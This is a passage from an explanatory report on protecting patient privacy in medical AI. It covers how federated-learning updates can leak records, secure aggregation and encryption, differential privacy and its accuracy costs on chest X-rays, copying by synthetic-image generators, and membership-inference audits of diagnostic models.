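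Projects also tend to build software that nobody reuses, and 78 of the 107 studies in the review had written their own. Projects that choose existing tools risk picking one that its developers abandon. Garcia-Dias and colleagues judge four of the eight main open-source engines no longer viable. In *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration*, Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026) add that a lasting service has to cope with organisations joining, leaving and changing their systems, while a pilot can run with a fixed group of partners.

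### What updates can reveal

Federated learning keeps the records at the hospital, but its updates are calculated from those records. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026) therefore warn, in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, that it is not private by default.

A model update can reveal the patient data used to compute it. The arithmetic is simplest for a model that takes a few numbers about each patient. Its first layer multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. If the hospital makes one training step on one patient, the change in each weight equals the change in the bias times the patient's corresponding value. Suppose the bias changes by 0.001, the weight for age by 0.061 and the weight for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, by 0.0023. Anyone who sees the update can divide the last two figures by the first and learn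 that the patient is 61 and has a creatinine level of 2.3.

If the hospital instead trains on two patients at once, aged 61 and 35, and the model's errors on them are equal, the same division gives 48, the average of their ages. Larger groups and repeated training steps make individual ages even harder to recover.

Attackers can recover an image by starting with a random one, calculating the update it would produce, and adjusting it until that update matches the real one. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in 2019 that this could recover both images and short pieces of text from small batches. Many language models store a row of numbers for each word or part of a word, and in simple forms of training only the rows for words in the training text change. An update can therefore also reveal which words are in a note, including a rare surname.

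These attacks work best when a hospital trains on a few records for a single step. They are much harder when it trains for several epochs on thousands of patients, which is more usual. However, a dishonest server can send out a model altered so that the hospital's updates reveal more about its records. Before joining, a hospital can test the risk by attacking its own update.

### Hiding the updates

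Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

In the earlier example, the hospitals' contributions before division were 200, 1,200 and 3,000. Suppose the first and second hospitals share the number 700, the first and third share 2,500, and the second and third share 400. They then send:

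- first hospital: 200 + 700 + 2,500 = 3,400
- second hospital: 1,200 − 700 + 400 = 900
- third hospital: 3,000 − 2,500 − 400 = 100

The total is still 4,400, and dividing by 10,000 patients gives 0.44. The server learns nothing else useful from the three messages. If a hospital loses its connection halfway through, its secret numbers no longer cancel, so real systems need a way to recover those numbers.

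With homomorphic encryption, the server adds up encrypted updates without decrypting them, and the hospitals, which hold the key, decrypt the result. Truhn, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) used this approach on radiology and pathology images in *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis*. Training a whole model on encrypted records is much harder than encrypting only the averaging, and *Assessing the Evolution and Influence of Medical Open Databases on Biomedical Research* describes it as still too slow for many complex tasks. Secure multiparty computation is a wider family of methods in which several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other.

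Trusted hardware uses a processor with a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The hospitals can check which program is running there before they send anything.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each hospital's update, but not the total | The server and the other hospitals | Extra messages, and a repair step when a site drops out |
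| Homomorphic encryption | Each update and the total | The server | Slower computing, larger files, and a key to guard |
| Secure multiparty computation | Each party's input | The other parties, unless enough of them collude | Heavy network traffic and complex set-up |
| Trusted hardware | The updates while the server averages them | The people who run the server | Special processors, and trust in a manufacturer whose designs may have flaws |

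When a network has only two hospitals, as several recent ones do, secure aggregation can't hide their updates from each other, because each can subtract its own from the total. None of these methods stops the finished model from leaking patient details, which can happen however it was trained. A formal guarantee that limits this risk requires differential privacy, which adds noise.

### Contracts, control and faulty sites

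Each hospital still needs a legal ground and any necessary ethics approval to train on its own patients' records. Under the EDPB's draft approach to anonymity, whether an update is personal data should depend on who receives it and what they could realistically learn from it. If the server receives an update from 6,000 patients only as part of a total, that update may well be anonymous for the server's operator. This is much less certain for an unprotected update from the smallest Brazilian hospital, which had 86 patients. If an update is personal data, the hospital needs a contract with the operator, and the rules on transfers apply when the update is sent abroad. It is therefore safer to draft the contract as if updates were personal data.

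*Federated learning in cancer imaging* recommends that partners agree on who may start training, who approves updates, who keeps the logs and who responds when something goes wrong. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* found that most of the 17 mental-health systems it reviewed did not specify who was accountable for updates, logging or reporting a breach.

The contract also has to cover the model. Every hospital receives the shared weights in each round, so any of them could keep a copy or pass it on. The partners need to settle who may publish or sell the model, and what happens if a hospital leaves, since the model will still reflect that hospital's patient data.

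Software can enforce some of these rules. FLIP sends jobs only to hospitals that have approved the project. Since September 2026, the platform's central administrators have been unable to record an approval on a hospital's behalf, although the UK–Thailand trial ran on an older version without this protection. The iron-deficiency project reports that its software blocks forbidden actions before anything leaves the site. Garcia-Dias and colleagues, who are developing a rival platform, examined the public code for that project's platform and found a check on only one kind of request. Others can check this finding against the same code.

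A hospital can also damage the model, on purpose or by accident. In the earlier example, if the smallest hospital returns 20 instead of 0.2, the new weight becomes 2.42 instead of 0.44. The server could use the median of the returned values, which is 0.4 with the correct figures and 0.5 with the false one. But a median tends to ignore an honest hospital whose patients are unusual, such as a children's hospital, and those patients are often the reason for collaborating. Secure aggregation makes the problem worse because it hides which hospital sent the odd value.

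One of the 71 sites in FeTS had incorrect tumour outlines, but the shared model stayed accurate, probably because the other 70 sites diluted the error. Pati and colleagues could correct faults during training if they visibly lowered the overall score. They found subtler faults only afterwards, by looking for sites where the model scored unusually badly.

The server can also be a threat to the hospitals. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a security warning from August 2026 about MONAI, a medical imaging toolkit that several federated systems use. The flaw could let someone who had taken over the server run their own code on a hospital's computer. The attacker could then copy the records, and encrypting the updates would not prevent this. Hospitals should therefore limit what the training software can reach on their network.

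### Sending a model only to be tested

In federated evaluation, each hospital receives a finished model, runs it on its own patients' data and returns only the scores. No hospital can alter the model, and the scores reveal much less than a training update. FLIP separates training jobs from evaluation jobs, so a hospital can see which kind it is approving. The platform can also test several models at once on the same patients, which compares them more fairly than using results from different studies.

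Leaving the records at each hospital suits a developer who wants to know whether a model works elsewhere. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* explains that models often do worse at hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. The FeTS team therefore ran a competition that tested tumour-outlining models at many hospitals without collecting the scans.

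The results should include each hospital's score as well as the average, because doctors need to know how well the model works at their own hospital. In the German pathology project, a breast-cancer model averaged a Dice score of 0.764, but it scored 0.854 in Leipzig and 0.661 in Cologne.

Scores for very small groups can still reveal information about a patient, so hospitals should set a minimum group size and limit repeated tests, as secure environments do when checking their results. The developer also takes a risk, because every hospital that runs the test receives a copy of the model's weights unless the software blocks access to them.

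A low score may also come from mistakes in the hospital's labels, as it did at the FeTS site with the wrong outlines. The developer can't see the scans, so someone at the hospital has to check a sample of the cases the model appeared to get wrong.

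## Limiting what a release reveals: differential privacy and synthetic records

A finished model can reveal something about a patient whose records trained it, even if the hospitals' updates were encrypted. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the calculation, so that the result would be nearly as likely if any one record had been missing. It works for tables of counts, trained models and synthetic records.

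### The definition

Take two datasets, S and S′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. A randomised method M, such as a training program, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, the probability of any result when a person's record is included is at most e^ε times its probability without that record, plus a small allowance δ. The EDPB's test makes the same comparison, with and without John Smith's record, but differential privacy covers every possible record and result.

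An old survey method shows where the factor comes from. A clinic asks patients whether they use illegal drugs, and each patient secretly gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Drug users say "yes" three times as often as other patients, so one answer can change the odds that a patient uses drugs by at most a factor of three. That factor is e^ε, which makes ε about 1.1. If 200 of 1,000 patients use drugs, about 350 should say "yes", and the clinic can still estimate the number of drug users from that count.

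The allowance δ has to be tiny. A method that published each patient's full record with probability 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.0001, yet it would expose about ten people in a dataset of 100,000. Researchers therefore usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy doesn't depend on guessing which facts an attacker knows, and processing the result further can't weaken its guarantee. However, each new release from the same records adds to the total ε, so people often call ε a privacy budget. Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts, such as smokers' higher risk of lung cancer.

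### Training a model with DP-SGD

The standard way to train a model under differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which uses each record's gradient. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how to change that weight to reduce the model's error on the record.

1. The program picks a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
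2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a set limit down to that limit.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for every weight, and updates the model.
5. A program called an accountant works out how much of the privacy budget training has used so far. Training stops before the total passes the chosen ε.

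Suppose a model has two weights and the limit on a gradient's length is 4. One record's gradient is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the program multiplies both numbers by 0.8 to get (2.4, 3.2). Another record's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1 and stays as it is. No record can change the sum of the gradients by more than 4, so the program can calculate how much noise it needs to hide any one record.

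*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to sort 50,000 everyday photographs. Training ran for 2,000 steps on batches of about 16,000 photographs, with noise 9.4 times the clipping limit, and ended with ε = 8. Thousands of photographs that push a weight in the same direction easily outweigh that noise, but a handful of photographs can't.

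The model classified 81.4% of test photographs correctly, but only 56.8% with a stricter ε of 1. A model first trained on a different, unprotected photograph collection classified 94.7% correctly at the same ε of 1, so pretraining affected accuracy more than the change in ε did.

### What a given ε promises

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's data went into a release. The attacker's true-positive rate is the share of people in the data whom the attack correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the data whom it wrongly flags. If E is the set of results that lead the attacker to say "in the data", the definition gives a limit directly:

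true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, an ε of 1 caps the true-positive rate at about 2.7%. An ε of 8 multiplies the 1% by nearly 3,000, so the formula gives almost no protection. (Applying the definition to the attacker's "not in the data" answers gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 that is still over 99.9%.)

The formula is too pessimistic for DP-SGD because a single pair of ε and δ only partially describes the privacy of a training run. An accountant can calculate the full relationship between the two error rates. The last column of the table uses the conversion that Gomez and colleagues recommend, which they found nearly exact for runs of at least 400 steps with noise at least twice the clipping limit.

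| ε, with δ = 0.00001 | Highest true-positive rate from the formula | Highest true-positive rate from fuller accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 37% |

*All figures are for a false-positive rate of 1%.*

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the training data. At ε = 8, the attack could correctly flag up to 26 of those 100 but would also wrongly flag about 99 of the others, so roughly four out of five flags would be wrong. This still protects patients, but much less than ε = 1, where the attacker would correctly flag two patients and wrongly flag about 100 other people.

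The same limits apply to attempts to reconstruct a record or infer a missing detail. If an attacker had a 1% chance of guessing a patient's record without the model, access to the model could raise that chance to at most 26% at ε = 8. All these figures assume a worst-case attacker who may know every other record. Most real attackers know far less and should do worse.

Two values of ε are comparable only if δ is the same. Gomez and colleagues show that training with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than training with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They want developers to report a single number, μ, instead. Under this measure, the attack is as hard as guessing whether one random draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ. A smaller μ means the curves overlap more, so privacy is stronger. An ε of 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ of 1.67. They calculate a μ of 2.70 for the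 method that protects US census tables, at which an attack could reach a true-positive rate of about 65% with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Differential privacy can't support a guarantee that nobody can re-identify the people in a database, because any useful ε leaves some risk. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software vendor who makes this promise. NIST's advice on judging such claims is in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

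### Counting patients instead of images

Differential privacy protects whatever the program treats as one record. If a patient has ten X-rays in the training set and the program clips each one separately, all ten can shift the model in the same direction. In the worst case, the patient's ε is ten times the ε for one image, and δ grows even faster. At ε = 1 per image, fuller accounting limits an attacker's true-positive rate to 2.0% for a patient with one X-ray and about 65% for a patient with ten.

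Very sick patients have the most scans, notes and blood tests, so a privacy guarantee for each record protects them least. To fix this, the training program can pick patients at random instead of images, compute one gradient from all of a patient's images, and clip that gradient. The noise then has a larger effect because there are fewer patients than images. ChestX-ray14, for example, has more than three times as many images as patients.

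A patient can also appear twice under different codes, for instance after treatment at two hospitals in a federated network. The program would count this patient as two people unless the hospitals could match the records.

### The cost in accuracy for chest X-rays

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*, measured how much DP-SGD worsens diagnostic performance, using 805,603 chest X-rays from six datasets. They trained models to identify four conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and X-rays with no finding. They trained separate models on five of the datasets with and without DP-SGD, starting each time from a pretrained model.

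One starting model was trained on labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet), another on a much larger set of unlabelled images (DINOv3), and the third on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays with the same five labels. The table gives the average AUC for ε between 3 and 10, the loosest privacy setting.

| Dataset | Training images | No differential privacy | Start: ImageNet | Start: DINOv3 | Start: chest X-rays |
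|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 15,000 | 0.928 | 0.761 | 0.815 | 0.914 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 86,524 | 0.777 | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.750 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 88,480 | 0.895 | 0.766 | 0.774 | 0.858 |
| CheXpert (US) | 128,355 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.772 |
| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 153,537 | 0.888 | 0.786 | 0.811 | 0.853 |

Differential privacy lowered AUC by 0.014 to 0.051 in models pretrained on chest X-rays and by 0.102 to 0.167 in models pretrained on ImageNet. The larger loss would make most of the ImageNet-pretrained models useless in a clinic. Tightening ε to below 1 lowered AUC by at most another 0.020 in the models pretrained on chest X-rays, so a hospital with a good starting model may get much stronger privacy with a small further loss in AUC.

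Even the smaller losses would matter to patients. On CheXpert, the best private model detected 72.1% of findings on average, against 78.3% for the ordinary model, and it raised slightly more false alarms.

Differential privacy reduces performance most on small datasets. On a tenth of PadChest, about 8,800 images, training without it reached an AUC of 0.843. Private training with DINOv3 and ε below 1 reached 0.646 on this subset, compared with 0.756 on the full dataset. Pooling the five training sets, 471,896 images in total, did not eliminate the loss, as the model pretrained on chest X-rays still lost between 0.025 and 0.078 in AUC at the loosest privacy setting.

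Starting from a model pretrained on chest X-rays worked well, but the privacy guarantee covers only the hospital's own images and doesn't protect the patients in MIMIC-CXR. Models built from MIMIC are meant to stay on PhysioNet, so a hospital that used this method to make a model safe for open release might not be able to release it openly. It would need a large collection of X-rays with fewer restrictions, and many specialties have no such collection.

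These results may somewhat overstate the accuracy loss from differential privacy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used batches of about 128 images, and larger batches generally reduce the effect of the noise but need more computing power. However, their ε applies to each image instead of each patient, and a per-patient guarantee would probably reduce accuracy further. They also tested only convolutional networks, an older design for image models, and note that transformers, the design behind language models, have lost more accuracy under DP-SGD in earlier studies.

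### Which patients lose most

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can change the model, so a pattern that only a few patients share is hard to learn. If 20 patients have a rare disease, their clipped gradients may be too small to stand out from the noise. Clipping also shrinks the largest gradients, which often come from unusual patients whom the model gets wrong. The patient-level audit that Nature Asia (2026) summarises found that people with distinctive data are also the most exposed to attack, so differential privacy may reduce the model's accuracy most for the patients who most need the protection.

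Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not test rare diseases, but they compared patients by age and sex. Differences were mostly small between men and women but larger between age groups. On PadChest, the AUC gap between the best and worst of three age groups was 0.033 without differential privacy. At the loosest privacy setting, it grew to 0.074 when training started from ImageNet weights and 0.082 from DINOv3 weights, but only to 0.045 from weights pretrained on chest X-rays. Patients over 70 fared especially badly, with accuracy 11 percentage points lower than for everyone else when training started from ImageNet weights and ε was below 1.

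The largest age gap in the study, 0.122 on VinDr-CXR, is weak evidence because the test set had only 69 images of people over 70. On the German data, the method did not widen the gap. Differential privacy seems to enlarge differences that already exist, mainly when the starting model is poor.

### How a computer makes synthetic records

Synthetic records are artificial patient records that a model produces after learning from real ones. For a table, the model learns how the columns vary together, such as how often women in their fifties have high blood pressure, and then generates new rows with similar patterns.

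Most recent work on synthetic scans uses diffusion models. During training, the computer adds noise to real scans in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. To make a new scan, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Latent diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the scan, which takes much less computing. A developer can also supply a label to control what the model generates. The model in *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer’s Disease* uses one to generate a scan of either a healthy brain or one with the disease.

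An older method, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

A synthetic scan can look convincing and still be useless for research. The usual test of usefulness is to train a model only on synthetic records, evaluate it on data from real patients, and compare its performance with that of a model trained on real records.

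Akbar, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images*, used synthetic scans to train models that outline brain tumours, then tested the models on 56 real patients. They compared synthetic scans from four GANs and a diffusion model, using two collections of real scans. In the larger collection, with 1,195 training patients, a standard outlining model reached a Dice score of 0.795 when trained on real scans, 0.727 when trained on scans from the diffusion model and 0.692 when trained on scans from the best GAN.

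In the smaller collection, with 313 patients, the diffusion model's scans were as useful as real ones, with a Dice score of 0.730 against 0.729 for real scans. But many of the synthetic scans closely resembled training scans, and Akbar and colleagues attributed several of the model's good scores to copying. A generator that only reproduced its training scans would pass the usefulness test, so hospitals need a separate test for copying.

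The standard measures of image quality didn't help much either. They ranked the generators differently from the tumour-outlining test, and they can't detect copies.

### Finding copies of real patients

Comparing scans pixel by pixel misses a copy that the generator has rotated slightly. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to turn each scan into a short list of numbers. Two versions of the same scan produce similar lists, while different scans produce very different ones.

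They counted a synthetic scan as a copy if it was closer to a training scan than a set threshold. To choose the threshold, they found the most similar real scan that the generator had never seen for each training scan. They then set the threshold so that only 5% of training scans had an unseen match closer than that.

The study generated as many synthetic scans as there were training scans, with two widely used diffusion programs for the three-dimensional scans and one for the X-rays. The ranges in the table show the results from the two programs.

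| Scans | Number in training | Training scans that reappeared as copies | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sections of heart CT | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

On average, 37.2% of the training scans reappeared among the synthetic scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies of training scans. Dar and colleagues reported the same averages in the version published online in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2025.

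False alarms can't explain these figures. When Dar and colleagues ran the check on X-rays the generator had not trained on, it flagged 5.9%, compared with 33% of the training X-rays. Two experts also looked at 50 of the X-ray copies, and each rejected only six. They judged most of the rest to be copies with small differences, such as a missing wire or blood vessel.

A real scan copied into a synthetic dataset has no name on it, but someone with a named X-ray of the same patient could match the two and learn what the copy shows. The release would then expose a real patient, although it was labelled synthetic.

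Dar and colleagues found that copying depends heavily on how developers train the generator:

- **Length of training:** Longer training produced more copies in every dataset.
- **Number of scans:** With 5,000 X-rays, the generator copied about 2,700 of them. With 20,000 it copied about 3,500, so each patient's risk fell by two thirds but the number of patients exposed rose. Limiting the training steps on the 20,000 X-rays cut the share copied from 17.7% to 5.7%.
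- **Altered images:** Flipping and slightly rotating the scans during training cut the share of X-rays copied from 33% to 5.6%, about the rate of false alarms. It barely helped with the heart scans, where the share fell from 41% to 36%. It also blurred some fine detail.
- **Size of the generator:** Smaller networks copied less, except on the tiny heart dataset. The Alzheimer's project kept its network small for this reason.

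Switching to another kind of generator is not a simple fix. One GAN made reasonable X-rays without copying any training images, but a GAN for three-dimensional scans made unrealistic images. A third type, based on transformers, copied between 40% and 58% of the three-dimensional training scans, at least as large a share as the diffusion models did.

Unusual patients may again be at greater risk. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that synthetic tumours resembled the training data more closely than synthetic healthy anatomy did, probably because each tumour has a distinctive shape and position. The paper also warns that researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a copy. A hospital that reports "no copies found" therefore needs to publish its threshold and its false-alarm rate.

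### When synthetic records are worth sharing

Synthetic records are most useful when the real ones are hard to get. A student can use them to learn to handle intensive-care data, and a researcher can write and test code on them while waiting for a permit to use the real data. Developers can also use them for early training. *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation* describes a breast MRI model trained first on synthetic scans. Results that will affect patients still need checking on real data, because a generator can miss rare cases or produce false patterns.

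Akbar and colleagues suggest that the GDPR should not apply to images that belong to no specific person, though they call for more legal research. Given the rate of copying, a hospital can't assume that its synthetic images meet that condition. The EDPB's draft guidelines also apply the No Inference criterion to synthetic records. Without a formal guarantee, the hospital should test a synthetic dataset as it would any other de-identified release.

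Deleting the copies before release helps but doesn't solve the problem. Dar and colleagues' check missed about a fifth of the copies that a person spotted among the brain scans. They also describe training a second generator only on the synthetic scans that passed the check, though this may reduce image quality.

Publishing a fixed set of checked images is much safer than publishing the generator itself. Anyone with the generator can make as many scans as they like, and a larger batch will contain copies of more patients' scans. Publishing a smaller set may reduce this exposure but does not guarantee privacy. *Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) compresses a large image collection into a few synthetic images per diagnosis. Du, Li and colleagues warn that their method does not provide differential privacy and that users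 still need to check for copying and membership inference.

Differential privacy offers firmer protection. If a hospital trains the generator with DP-SGD, the guarantee covers the generator and all the records it produces, however many there are. This limits the risk even if the hospital can't recognise copies of real records, but the hospital must still measure privacy loss per patient.

A hospital can create differentially private synthetic tables without DP-SGD. It counts the patients in each combination of age band, sex and diagnosis, adds noise to every count, and draws artificial patients from the noisy counts. If each patient appears once, ε = 1 requires noise that changes a count by about 1 on average. A group of 3,000 patients with heart failure is barely affected, but a group of three with a rare disease could come out as one or five. The hospital must also add noise to the empty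 combinations, because an exact zero would reveal that the data contain no such patient. With dozens of columns, nearly all combinations are empty, and the noise would fill the table with implausible patients. Practical methods therefore publish counts for only a few columns at a time and lose some of the relationships between columns that are not counted together.

Differential privacy is less certain to work for synthetic scans. Dar and colleagues mention differentially private diffusion models as a possible remedy but did not test them. The generators they studied were trained on 242 to 20,000 scans, and DP-SGD did badly on small X-ray datasets even at the easier task of recognising a few conditions. A hospital with 900 knee scans would probably get either poor images or a large ε. It would do better to share the real scans with vetted users, or in a secure environment, than to post synthetic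 ones openly. A network with several hundred thousand X-rays has a much better chance of making useful, private synthetic images.

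## Auditing a trained model before it leaves

A generator that copies a patient's scan exposes that patient directly. A diagnostic model can also retain details of individual patients in its weights, even though it only returns a prediction, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. A data holder should measure how much the model retains before sharing it with anyone outside.

### How patient details get into a model

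The simplest case is a decision tree, which sorts patients into groups called leaves using a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60. It then predicts the most common outcome in each leaf. The default settings in scikit-learn, a popular software library, allow a leaf to hold a single patient. The tree then predicts that patient's own outcome, and a colleague who knows his age and blood pressure could follow the questions to learn that outcome.

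Neural networks, the usual choice for scans and notes, have no leaves, but they can memorise individual records in a similar way. Thousands of ordinary pneumonia X-rays push the weights in a similar direction, so no single one matters much. The network can reduce its error on a very unusual X-ray only by fitting the peculiarities of that image. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, by Moritz Knolle and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, cites theoretical work suggesting that a model has to fit such records to reach its best accuracy on new patients. If so, a model that works well for rare diseases will probably memorise the records of some patients who have them.

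Doctors often copy text from one clinical note into the next, so the same sentence about a patient may appear many times in a language model's training data, which makes the model more likely to reproduce it.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Membership inference is the usual way to measure memorisation in a model that only makes predictions. It works because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on.

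The attacker has a patient's record and sees the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis. The attacker estimates how likely that confidence would be if the model had trained on the record and if it had not, then picks the better explanation.

A data holder can measure the risk for each patient more directly, because it has all the records and can train as many models as it can afford. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. They converted each confidence p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives values that roughly follow a bell curve. The attack AUC for one record is then:

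attack AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained on the record, and m₀ and s₀ are the corresponding values for models that weren't. Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

Suppose all the standard deviations are 0.5. For an ordinary X-ray, the average log-odds might be 1.3 for models trained with it and 1.2 for models trained without it, or about 79% and 77% confidence. The attack AUC is then 0.56, barely better than guessing. For an unusual X-ray, the averages might be 2.2 and 0.4, or about 90% and 60% confidence. The attack AUC is then 0.99, so anyone who has that X-ray can tell almost for certain whether the model trained on it.

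### When membership is a diagnosis

Learning that someone's record helped train a model is often harmless. It reveals little more than a visit if the training data cover everyone who came to a large emergency department, but it reveals the diagnosis if they cover patients of an HIV clinic.

The attacker must already have some of the patient's data, so the harm depends on what else they learn from finding that the patient is in the training set. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An employer's medical service might hold an employee's routine blood results without knowing that the employee has cancer. If it found that those results were in the training set, it would learn of the cancer.

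### Seven datasets and 200 models each

Knolle and colleagues ran this audit on seven public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or neither |
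| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Eye disease and its severity |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ECGs | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

The models were fairly small, with about 1.5 million weights, and the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting, or learning the training records too closely. They also scored each patient by their most exposed record, because an attacker who recognises one record as training data knows that the patient was in the training set.

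On average, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset they succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients. Such a small group barely changes the average. If 100 of 10,000 patients have an attack AUC of 0.99 and the rest have 0.50, the average is about 0.505.

Using each patient's highest score exaggerates the risk slightly. With 100 models on each side, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. The women in EMBED have about 18 mammograms each, and the highest of 18 such scores would be around 0.57 by chance, which is too low to explain scores close to 1.

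Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker had only part of their record. For emergency visits, age, sex, main complaints and vital signs were enough to expose some patients. In the ECG dataset, one of the 12 leads was enough to expose some people, which matters because many smartwatches record a single lead.

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two models from TorchXRayVision, a public library of chest X-ray models. They used only one other public model for comparison and trained no models themselves. The attack AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model. These figures are hard to interpret because the people outside each model's training set were patients of a different hospital. A model may be more confident on scans from its own hospital even if it didn't train on them, so part of the AUC may reflect which hospital a scan came from rather than whether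 it was in the training set. The researchers point out that a real attacker might face the same mixture.

### Larger models and smaller groups

The risk grew quickly with model size. Knolle and colleagues counted the skin images with an attack AUC of at least 0.95. There were none for the smallest network and 1 in 10,000 for a larger one. For two still larger vision transformers, a newer type of network, the rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The largest also diagnosed much better, partly because it had first trained on 14 million everyday photographs, so a hospital would be tempted to choose it.

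On CheXpert, the risk was lower overall but still rose with model size, and the vision transformers were worse at diagnosis than the smaller networks. Choosing a transformer there would have exposed more patients without improving diagnosis. The researchers recommend checking whether the gain in accuracy justifies a larger model.

They then looked at the 1% of records with the highest scores. In the emergency data, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, were overrepresented in this group by 126% relative to their share of the dataset, Black patients by 31% and patients with cancer by 18%. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common as expected, although the models had been trained only to judge breast density, without tumour labels.

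Most of the over-represented groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset. But the link between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, so size can't explain all of the difference. The comparisons by race in the mammography data are also hard to interpret, because breast density differs between the groups.

### What protects patients, and the limits of the study

Knolle and colleagues tested differential privacy on two datasets, and it lowered the risk for patients in both. At their strictest setting, an ε of 1, a few patients still had scores above the limit that the guarantee implies. These patients had several records each, and the researchers conclude that full protection requires a guarantee for each patient.

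The study covers only membership inference against models that classify records. It leaves open whether the same patients are more exposed to other attacks, such as extracting whole records from a generator. It also assumes that the attacker can only submit records and see predictions, which it describes as realistic for a carefully deployed model. Publishing the weights gives attackers more information, so this kind of audit may understate the risk of an open release.

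Repeating all the experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics card, so a hospital could audit one small model this way. Training 200 copies of a large language model is impractical, so auditors of such models need other tests.

### How much to trust a flag

When few of the candidates were in the training data, most of the people an attack flags as members may not have been in it, as in the earlier example at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker has records of 1,000 people, 10 of whom were in the training cohort, and the attack has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 8 of the 10 members and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 others, so fewer than half of the roughly 18 people flagged were in the cohort.

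A flagged person has a 45% chance of being in the cohort, compared with 1% for a randomly chosen person on the list. This is weak evidence about any one person, but much stronger than what the attacker had before. If the cohort came from an HIV clinic, an insurer that quietly avoided all 18 flagged people would harm the 10 who were never patients there as well as the 8 who were.

The result also changes if the attacker already suspects someone. If a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his former wife attended the clinic, a flag from the same attack raises that to almost 99%. Low average accuracy is therefore reassuring about large-scale searches, where most candidates are outside the cohort, but much less so about searches for one particular person.

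### Auditing models of health records

Models like Foresight, the paused NHS project, learn from patient histories written as sequences of medical codes. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, designed six tests for them and tried these on EHRMamba2, which had trained on MIMIC-IV:

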